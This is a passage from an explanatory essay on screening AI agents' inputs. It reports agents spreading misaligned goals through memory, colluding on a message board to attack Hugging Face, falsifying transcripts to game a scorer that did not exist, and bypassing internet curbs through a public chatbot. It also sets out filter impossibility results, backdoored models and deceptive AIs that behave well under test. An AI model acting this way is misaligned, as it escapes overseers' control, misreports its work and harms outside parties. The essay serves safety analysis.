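The whole chain succeeded in 58% of runs when the prompt stated the goal outright, and in 18% when it described only what the agent cared about. With neutral prompts, no agent pursued the goal. These percentages measure what could happen after an agent has become misaligned, not how often agents become misaligned.

Das and colleagues also tried an input check, in which a language model read each note before it entered memory and dropped those that looked adversarial. In the 156 combinations of scenario and model that they used to compare defences, the check cut success from 71% of runs to 34%. Removing the memory tool cut it to 11%, because the first agents often wrote the goal to a file instead, where later agents found it less reliably. The check worked better on plainly harmful goals than on goals that were wrong only in context.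 Across the main experiment, success fell from 48% to 14% for the plainly harmful goals and from 68% to 40% for the others, which can read like ordinary policies or lessons learned when written as notes.

Checking the notes' source doesn't help much here, since they come from the company's own agent, which most source checks would trust. Later agents sometimes did better than the check. Das and colleagues followed ten notes through up to 100 unrelated sessions. In one case, an agent wrote in memory that the inherited instruction was malicious, and the harmful behaviour stopped. But five of the eight notes in memories that grew substantially kept nearly their full effect through all 100 sessions.

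### Misalignment that spreads after release

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that misalignment spreading between copies of a model during deployment could undermine the tests companies run before release. A model may have mostly good aims and adopt a bad one only in rare situations, such as when it gets an unusually ambitious task in the real world, so testers may never see it. If the agent then leaves traces of the aim in shared code, memory files or public posts, other copies can pick it up from what they read. A long-term aim is more likely to spread because it also gives the agent a reason to recruit help.

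Redwood Research considers this the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile behaviour, because it requires less skill than deceiving testers throughout training. In the same post, Redwood judged the outcome quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were poor at stealth and long-term planning. There is a precedent from 2025, when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X for a period, a trait that spread through posts. Of the company reports Redwood reviewed, only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed the danger.

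Spread of this kind has to pass through something an agent reads, so input checks could help catch it even when no outside attacker is involved, provided that companies treat memory files, summaries of earlier work and messages from other agents as inputs. Screening all of them would be expensive, and a company may not be allowed to read some of them.

*Continuation evaluations* measure how susceptible a model is to misbehavior already in its history. The tester gives the model a history in which an agent has begun to misbehave, and records whether the model carries on, corrects the problem or ignores it. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports such tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, working with Anthropic. Another model generated realistic attempts to sabotage safety research. The testers cut these attempts off at various points and had Claude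 models continue from there.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

None of these models began sabotage on its own in UK AISI's other tests. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued an attempt whose history included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as something different from what its private reasoning described. The rate was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute doesn't know why they differ. Researchers working with it are building a test that also covers other routes, such as memory files, shared repositories and messages between agents.

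Some models can tell that someone else wrote the history, which complicates the results. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the test is still worth running because, to pass it consistently, a misaligned model would have to tell real histories from inserted ones, flag the misconduct in the inserted ones and never accidentally flag its own. But a model that recognises an inserted history may also behave better than it would in real use. When asked, all the models in the institute's tests could distinguish the test scenarios from real use.

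Newer models also have trouble with inherited work. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sessions they took over from a weaker model that had cheated on tests or written a false record. To pass, a model had to check the work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims about it. Five leading models passed 97% of the time when nothing was wrong, but only 81% when the earlier work was dishonest, with scores ranging from 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that repaired the work but told nobody also failed, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model went on cheating.

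### The message board and the chatbot

In two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, agents found new things to read by going through supporting infrastructure that engineers hadn't meant as a route for messages.

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, intending to keep them isolated from one another. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way, which left many agents with an impossible task. Some of them set up a shared message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

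At first, the agents mostly read questions and requests for help, but later they read ideas for cheating and assignments from other agents. On 11 July, agents on the board shared a way into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during that phase quickly joined in, though they recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. The investigators attribute this partly to a general inclination to help peers, and say that earlier training to collaborate may have contributed.

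The agents also responded to a check that didn't exist. They wrongly believed that the benchmark's automatic scorer would read their transcripts to see whether they had solved the task in the intended way, so many of them looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. The agents were acting much like Turner's child who wants a good evaluation. This also means that a company can't rely on an agent's own records to find out how the agent responds to screening.

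Like the overseer, the investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They warn that reading the transcripts may have brought collusion to these agents' attention, and that they can't rule out deception in the analysis.

In September, an agent in a training run had to identify the person behind a blog post from a set of clues, using only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent's search tool returned unrelated results, and that the agent eventually managed to send questions to a public chatbot. It first sent a test question about France, and the chatbot answered that the capital is Paris. After this test succeeded, the agent sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from the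 task and four asked about ways to reach the web.

An automatic stop failed, so a person stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it wouldn't resume training this one. According to OpenAI, the reward signal had already correctly penalised the behaviour. A penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey a restriction, particularly when every permitted approach has failed.

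In both incidents, the agents responded to obstacles by opening routes that nobody had thought of as inputs. A check on web pages would probably not have covered any of that traffic. Neither incident tested a classifier or an origin list.

### Retraining and stable points

Developers also respond to checks, by retraining agents and recalibrating detectors on recent runs, whose contents depend on the previous agent and check. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this *performative prediction*, because predictions help produce the data later used to test them. For example, a bank that predicts a default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

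Let θ be whatever the developer sets, such as a threshold or a model's weights, and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from using it. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on a data point z, each round of retraining chooses

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₖ).

A *stable point* is a setting that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is the best one for the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues give a condition for repeated retraining to reach such a point. It uses three constants:

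- ε limits how far the data distribution moves when θ changes by one unit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or θ change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of θ. A more sharply curved loss pins down the best setting more firmly.

If εβ/γ is less than 1, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never converge. In simulations based on credit applications, Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining converged when applicants adapted their data slightly to the lender's model, but could fail to when they adapted it strongly.

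### A threshold that drifts

A novelty check with a regularly updated threshold shows how this can go wrong. Take a company that looks at every page its agents tried to open, finds for each run the novelty score that only 1% of the pages exceeded, and sets the new threshold to the average of these scores. With a looser threshold, agents read stranger pages, which lead them to try still stranger ones. Suppose that this makes the next threshold equal to 1 plus 0.5 times the current one:

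θₖ₊₁ = 1 + 0.5θₖ.

Averaging is the same as minimising the squared error ½(z − θ)², for which β and γ are both 1. So the convergence factor is ε, which is 0.5 here. The table compares this with a factor of 1.2.

| Round | Threshold with a factor of 0.5 | Threshold with a factor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 32.2 |

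With a factor of 0.5, the threshold moves half the remaining distance to 2 every round, so it settles at twice its original value. The check would stop a page with a score of 1.8 at the start but admits it from the third round onwards. This triggers no alarm, because each new threshold flags about 1% of the pages from the runs used to set it. With a factor of 1.2, the threshold never settles, and after ten rounds the check would stop almost nothing that it originally stopped.

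The threshold can also converge to an unsafe value. If pages with scores above 1.5 tend to mislead the agent, a stable threshold of 2 will admit some of them in every round. The company can detect the drift by keeping the original reference set and testing each new threshold on the same unfamiliar pages. It could also freeze the threshold at 1, but false alarms would then increase whenever the agents moved on to new kinds of legitimate work.

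### Refusals that never get corrected

A check that learns only from the inputs it admitted can't learn from its wrong refusals, because nobody finds out that the refused pages were harmless. When it wrongly admits a page, somebody may notice the damage and add the page to the training data as an example of a harmful page.

A check might read the first ten pages from each new forum and refuse the whole forum if any of them is manipulative. If 1% of a forum's pages are manipulative, the check has about a 10% chance of refusing it. After a refusal, the check receives no more pages from that forum, so its estimate of the share that are manipulative stays at 10% or more. If none of the first ten pages is manipulative, the check keeps receiving pages and can correct its estimate. Over time, most of the remaining errors are therefore mistaken refusals, and adding more admitted pages to the training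 data doesn't fix them.

The usual remedy is to review a random sample of the refused inputs. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 tasks a day, the classifier flags about 2,200 pages a day. Reviewing 1% of them at three minutes each would take a little over an hour. Each reviewed page then counts 100 times in retraining, to represent itself and 99 unreviewed pages. This sampling costs less than it would for a bank, which has to make a loan to find out whether the borrower repays it. A reviewer can read a refused page without giving it to the agent, but can't always tell whether it would have misled the agent. Giving the page to an isolated copy of the agent would test that more directly.

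### Agents that grow up behind a check

Screening during training also removes most of the examples that could teach an agent to resist manipulation. If 1 page in 1,000 is manipulative, a million training pages contain about 1,000 manipulative ones. If the check misses 1% of those, the agent sees only about ten, and they are the ones the check is worst at recognising.

Tests of the whole system can hide this weakness. As an illustration, an agent that has rarely encountered manipulative pages might obey half of those it reads, while an agent that encountered many in a sandbox might obey only 2%.

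| | Agent trained behind the check | Agent trained on manipulative pages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed with the check working | 1 manipulative page in 200 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Harmed with the check off | 1 in 2 | 1 in 50 |

With the check on, both agents avoid harm from at least 99.5% of the manipulative pages they try to open, so a company might see little reason to pay for the extra training. The difference between the agents becomes obvious when the check fails, an attacker finds wording it misses, or the agent receives messages by a route the check doesn't cover. Companies therefore need to test the agent with the check off, in an environment where it can't do damage.

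### DAgger

Screening is meant to keep an agent's inputs close to those it can handle. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a procedure from Ross and colleagues, instead trains the agent to handle the inputs it meets. Developers first train an agent to imitate an expert's demonstrations. The agent then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. The developers add these labelled situations to all the earlier data, train a new agent on the combined set and repeat the process.

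After enough rounds, at least one of the learners has a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, if some policy in its class can fit the collected data well. If mistakes are also easy to recover from, its total shortfall against the expert grows in proportion to the task's length instead of the length squared. After 15 rounds in a kart-racing game, the driver that Ross and colleagues trained never fell off the track. A driver trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off, however much data it had.

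Lauffer and colleagues adapted the idea to software agents. A student model works on a bug for a while, then the expert model takes over, and the student trains on the corrections. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, the relative improvement over ordinary imitation was 14% for the smaller student and 13% for the larger one. The gain is useful but far less clean than the result in the racing game. The benchmark measures only successful repairs, so the result does not show whether the students became harder to manipulate.

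Like the drifting threshold, DAgger is updated on data that the learner's own behaviour produced, but an expert supplies the right answers. If the agent begins to open stranger pages, the expert's judgement of what to do with them doesn't become more lenient as a result. The threshold does become more lenient, because it is based on whatever the agent has recently tried.

Keeping the old data matters less. If the company in the example set each threshold from the pooled runs of all rounds so far, weighting each round equally, the threshold with a factor of 1.2 would reach about 5.5 after ten rounds instead of 32. It would rise more slowly but still never settle.

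DAgger has its own drawbacks. The learner has to get into bad situations before the expert can label them, so training must take place somewhere that mistakes do no lasting harm. If the bad situation is a manipulative page, the expert has to read it and runs the same risks as any overseer. Kinds of page that never come up in training get no labels. If a company keeps its check on while collecting the data, the agent will again learn mostly about pages that the check admits.

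The two methods therefore suit different mistakes. The developer's agent can learn not to write pushy or useless forum replies by making those mistakes in a sandbox. Deciding whether to run a stranger's code on her machine is better left to a check, because a single mistake could leak her passwords.

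## What cannot be recognised as dangerous in advance

Relying on a check to screen the stranger's code assumes that the check can recognise the danger before the code runs. Better training data, thresholds and reviewers make this more likely. They don't help if the check has too little computing power to find the danger, or if the danger lies outside the input, in other documents, in the model that reads the input or in what the agent can do next.

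### Filters that cannot exist

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no efficient input filter can protect certain language models. The proof covers filters that read each prompt and either pass it to the model or reject it. Developers can test prompts on the model while building the filter, but the finished filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights. It must also let nearly all ordinary prompts through, because a filter that rejected everything would be safe but would make the model useless.

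Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, of an MIT course, give a detailed version of the theorem. For any language model M and any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, there exist a modified model M′ and a source of adversarial prompts such that:

- the adversarial prompts make M′ produce harmful outputs
- M′ answers nearly all ordinary prompts exactly as M would
- no filter that is much faster than M′ can tell the adversarial prompts from ordinary ones much better than by guessing

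Such a filter flags adversarial prompts about as often as ordinary ones. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts, it misses about 99% of adversarial ones, and more training data won't improve this.

The proof assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist, which are puzzles that are quick to set but take a long, fixed series of steps to solve. Nobody has proved that they exist, but cryptographers have had a plausible candidate since 1996, and some recent ones may withstand even quantum computers. The steps have to happen one after another, so a filter can't solve the puzzle faster by using more processors. If the model takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, for some constant ε between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion and ε is 0.5, for example, t^ε is a million.

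The theorem concerns M′, a model deliberately modified to cooperate with the attacker, so it doesn't show that the developer's agent is vulnerable. Gluch and colleagues stress that the result doesn't cover attacks on a fixed, honestly trained model. The theorem also concerns the worst prompts an adversary could write. Only measurements can show how often a classifier misses an injection on an average page.

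Ball and colleagues accept that their modified model is contrived, but point out that weaknesses once thought contrived have caused real losses. In 2016, an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million through smart contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform. This is a good reason not to treat an input filter as proof of safety, though it doesn't make models like M′ any more common. The theorem matters most to a company that downloads a model from a source it can't trust. Since M′ behaves like M on ordinary prompts, ordinary tests probably won't expose it, and a filter that uses little compute can't make up for that.

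Ball and colleagues prove that checks which alter prompts instead of rejecting them can also fail, if a watermark in a text can survive the kinds of edits they make. The proof doesn't cover drastic edits, such as reducing a page to a few fixed facts, but these remove most of the content the agent was looking for.

### A filter as capable as the agent

The theorem doesn't rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model, so a company could have a leading model read every page before the agent does. At the prices Chen and colleagues reported, screening the 200 pages of one task would cost $3.79 to $36.12 with a leading general-purpose model, compared with less than 4 cents with BrowseSafe-Guard. At 1,000 tasks a day, a company would pay about $3,800 to $36,000 a day instead of $36.

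Gluch and colleagues raise two further objections. If the filter is as capable as the model and more trustworthy, the company could use it instead of the model. If it isn't more trustworthy, somebody has to solve the same alignment problem for the filter. Both objections apply to a model that nobody trusts. The developer's company may trust its model well enough and only want to know whether a page will mislead the model. A second copy of the model with no tools and no task of its own can help with that, even though it is no more capable than the agent.

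A copy of the agent used as a filter would share some of the agent's weaknesses. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a model acting as its own filter would have missed about a quarter of the injections that succeeded against it. It would probably miss a larger share if the attacker could practise on the filter as well. Gluch and colleagues note that inputs designed to fool the filter might succeed even if it is as powerful as the agent.

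### Three true documents

Even a perfect judge of single pages would miss documents that are harmless one by one and misleading together. Suppose the developer's agent is about to carry out the clean install and wants to know whether a backup of the old version exists. It reads three documents:

- the company's backup policy, which states that a server copies the project folder every night
- the library's manual, which states that, from release 5 onwards, the library keeps saved copies of old versions in the project folder
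- a log from her machine, which shows that she is running release 5

All three are true and come from sources that any check would trust. Together they suggest that the saved copies are on the backup server. But last year, when the library was at release 4, it saved the version she needs to a different folder, which nobody backs up. The agent deletes everything, including the last copy she could trust.

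If any one of the three documents had been missing, the agent would have had a gap in its reasoning and a reason to look further. Checking documents one at a time can't prevent this mistake, because nothing is wrong with any of them individually. The check would have to examine all three together. A task of 200 pages contains 1,313,400 groups of three, and at two seconds per group, checking them all would take a month. Even with only one false alarm per million harmless groups, the check would average more than one false alarm per task.

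A check could instead keep everything the agent has read in the check's own context and judge each new page against it. This takes much less time, but the check has to store as much as the agent does, including notes from earlier sessions if the documents arrived weeks apart. It would also read the same true documents in the same order as the agent, so it might well reach the same false conclusion.

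Testing the agent's conclusion is much easier than testing every combination of documents. Before an irreversible step, software could require the agent to list the facts the step depends on, then search the backup server for the old version. One search would reveal the mistake, whichever documents had caused it. This works because software can look up whether the conclusion is true. If the three documents had led the agent to misdiagnose the crash, there might be nowhere to look up the right diagnosis.

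### Danger that depends on the reader

The same text can mislead one model and leave another unaffected. For example, a model trained on similar logs would read the developer's crash record correctly, but her agent might not.

Ball and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. If a model and an attacker share a secret key, there are prompts that make the model produce harmful outputs but that a filter without the key can't distinguish from ordinary prompts. The proof assumes only that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The filter can even have more computing power than the model, as long as it doesn't have enough to break the cryptography. Without the key, nobody can discover the danger by studying the text alone. As with M′, though, a model has such a key only if somebody has put it there.

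One remedy is to have a disposable copy of the agent read each page first. The company runs the copy in an isolated environment with imitation tools, gives it the page and the agent's history, watches what it does and then deletes it. Because the copy has the same weights as the agent, including any hidden key, it could react to a page that no outside filter would recognise as dangerous. Unlike a copy that only computes novelty scores, this one must be able to act, because the company judges the page by what the copy does.

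Whether anyone would notice the reaction depends on the page. If a planted command tells the agent to forward the developer's email, the copy will try to use the imitation email tool, which software can easily detect. But if the vendor's page convinces the copy that the free library is unsafe, the copy will recommend the paid product, as a well-informed agent would if the claim were true. The company could compare copies that read the page with copies that didn't, but useful pages change an agent's behaviour too, so a difference isn't enough to show manipulation.

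The copy may also react too late for the screening to catch it. After reading the library's manual, it would do nothing unusual, because the harm depends on two other documents. To reveal the harm, the copy would have to finish the task, reading pages the agent hasn't chosen yet. A capable copy might also recognise the test, as the models UK AISI examined could, and behave better than the agent would.

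Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so one copy may ignore a page that the agent then obeys. If a page misleads the agent 10% of the time, it takes 29 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad reaction. If the page misleads the agent 1 time in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 copies.

*Importance sampling* can greatly reduce this number. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes changing a model's activations to produce an unsafe version that resembles the original but is more likely to give harmful responses. The researchers sample n responses y₁ to yₙ from the unsafe version and correct for the difference between the two models:

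P(harm) ≈ (1/n) Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, p is the probability that the original model gives the response, and q is the probability that the unsafe version does. Suppose there is only one possible harmful response, which the original gives 1 time in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives half the time. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful, and each counts as 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001. In contrast, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful response.

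The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size for a given input. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses the same problem for models that act as agents. Both methods need a way to recognise a harmful response, so they would help more with planted commands than with false evidence. Running a copy 500 times for every page would also take far too much compute, though it might be worthwhile for a page that thousands of agents read.

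### What a perfect test record proves

Most companies test an agent on a collection of inputs before release instead of running copies on every page. Suppose the developer's company gives its agent N manipulative pages and the agent handles all of them correctly. If the agent fails on such a page with probability p, the chance of N successes in a row is (1 − p)^N. The highest failure rate that still gives this result a 5% chance is the p that solves

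(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

After 1,000 successes, the company can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure, but a rate of 0.2% or 0.1% could plausibly have produced none.

Whether 0.3% is good enough depends on how many manipulative pages the agents meet. The company in the earlier example runs 1,000 tasks a day, and its agents meet about 200 such pages a day. A failure rate of 0.3% would mean a failure about every 40 hours. To be 95% confident of less than one failure a year on average, the company would need 219,000 tests without a failure. If a test does fail and the developers retrain the agent, they have to start counting again, because a different model passed the earlier tests.

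The calculation also assumes that the test pages are independent, random examples of the pages the agent will encounter. A thousand variations on one injection provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests. If an attacker keeps trying pages until one works, that page isn't a random example either.

### Estimating failures that nobody has found

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center are trying to estimate failure rates too low to show up in tests. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two kinds of method on small language models with precisely defined input distributions. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, while the other methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations. Importance sampling did better, but both beat plain random sampling.

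However, a search can be too limited to find any failures. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the failure rate from the structure of the network, without finding an input that causes a failure. Suppose a detector classes an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all very active at once, and each is very active 1 time in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too low to measure by testing. But if all 20 respond to the same cause, they could be very active together as often as 1 time in 100.

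The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how such an estimate can go wrong. One layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The next layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers match. They always match, so the network always outputs 1. An estimator that models one layer at a time may not detect that the two computations are the same, and so may treat the answers as independent coin tosses that match half the time.

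The best results so far come from networks much simpler than any agent. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that calculates a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input. Random sampling with N samples is almost useless for estimating probabilities well below 1/N. With a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes came within 30% of the right answer for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N. If 10,000 tests showed no failures, for example, the company would know only that the failure rate was probably below 0.03%. With a method this accurate, it could estimate a rate of about 1 in a million.

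Those networks were untrained, though, with random weights. Language models are trained and have billions of parameters, and the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes merely matching random sampling as a potential major breakthrough even for a trained model with 432 parameters.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a different method to language models themselves, and describes it as diagnostic rather than defensive. A company with an accurate estimate might decide not to release an agent, or to give it fewer permissions, but the estimate wouldn't identify which pages to keep out.

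An estimate also applies only to the distribution of inputs used to calculate it. The Alignment Research Center considers a deceptive model that plans to misbehave when it receives one particular input that it expects to see after release. If the testers don't know about that input or can't produce it, their estimate won't account for the plan.

### Inputs too dangerous to test

Testers may also know which input worries them and still be unable to try it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term *dangerous inputs* for situations in which an AI has a real option to go rogue successfully, for example by escaping its developers' control. He counts the AI's whole situation as its input, including the text it reads, its tools, its permissions and its history.

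An input can be dangerous in this sense without being manipulative. Suppose the developer's agent opens a file that contains an administrator's password. The password is useless on an isolated test machine, but on the company's main server it might let the agent switch off its own monitoring. A content classifier would give the file the same score in both places. Carlsmith notes that even the amount of oversight can make the difference. If a company has enough reviewers to watch a tenth of its agents' sessions closely, they could stop a harmful action in those sessions, but the same action might succeed in the rest.

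Developers can't safely learn how an AI behaves on a dangerous input by giving it one, because if the AI takes the dangerous option, they may never regain control or get a second attempt. They have to infer its behaviour from what it does on safe inputs, and they have to be right the first time. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". Passing safe tests doesn't add to the N in 3/N for dangerous inputs, so that N stays at zero however many the AI passes.

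People make inferences of this kind all the time. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. He also imagines an AI trained not to press a button that gives it extra computing power, even though pressing it could help the AI work more effectively. The AI has never dealt with a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict what it would do with one, the developers could leave fans of several other teams out of the training, then check whether the AI still avoids the button with them. If it does, there is little reason to expect anything different with Dolphins fans.

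Testing an AI on safe inputs doesn't show how it will behave on dangerous ones if it is deliberately misleading its testers. Normally, developers who train an AI on one set of inputs and see it behave well on a second have some evidence of how it will behave on a third. But an AI that wants access to dangerous inputs, and knows which inputs its developers can safely test, will behave well on all of those regardless of what it plans to do later. Carlsmith considers ruling out this kind of deception the hardest part of the problem.

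An AI that isn't misleading anyone might still change when it gets a real opportunity to gain power. People who have been honest for years sometimes become corrupt when they first hold real power. Developers can study safe versions of this change, but these may leave out whatever makes the real one dangerous.

Developers could also offer the AI a fake opportunity to go rogue that it believes is real. Carlsmith thinks this may reveal something, but doesn't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable AI could recognise the fake and wait for a real one. Testing a disposable copy in an isolated environment has the same limitation. Isolation makes the test safe by preventing the copy from going rogue, so the test shows what the copy would do on a dangerous input only if the copy believes it can still go rogue.

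### Keeping an agent away from dangerous options

An AI only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, as Carlsmith argues in his essay and again in a later one, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. Screening could therefore help by making such inputs rarer. To do this, a check only has to recognise an option, without predicting what the agent would do with it, and recognising it often depends on permissions. For example, the developer's agent doesn't need an administrator's password to diagnose a crash, so software could remove passwords from every file before the agent reads it and leave the agent almost as useful.

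Some work leaves less room to restrict an agent's options. An agent that maintains a company's servers needs administrator access, and an agent that improves the monitoring of other agents has to work on the monitoring code. Carlsmith observes that the more high-impact work people want from an AI, the less they can restrict its options.

He also expects dangerous options to become more common as AI systems become more capable. A sufficiently skilled hacker can find a way out through most ordinary computer security, and a sufficiently skilled manipulator can find one through a long conversation with a person. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had found a way in that was not among the permissions their engineers had given them. Removing dangerous options in advance, for example by deleting passwords from files, works only for options that somebody has thought of.

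Suppose 20 of the company's 1,000 daily tasks require administrator access. Screening could keep the agents away from it in the other 980, and people could supervise the 20 closely. At half an hour per task, the supervision would take ten hours a day, which two people could manage. If agents later take over most of the company's administration and 500 tasks a day require this access, the same supervision would take 250 hours. The company would then have to give up some of the work, supervise it less closely, or trust agents with options that nobody has been able to test them on.
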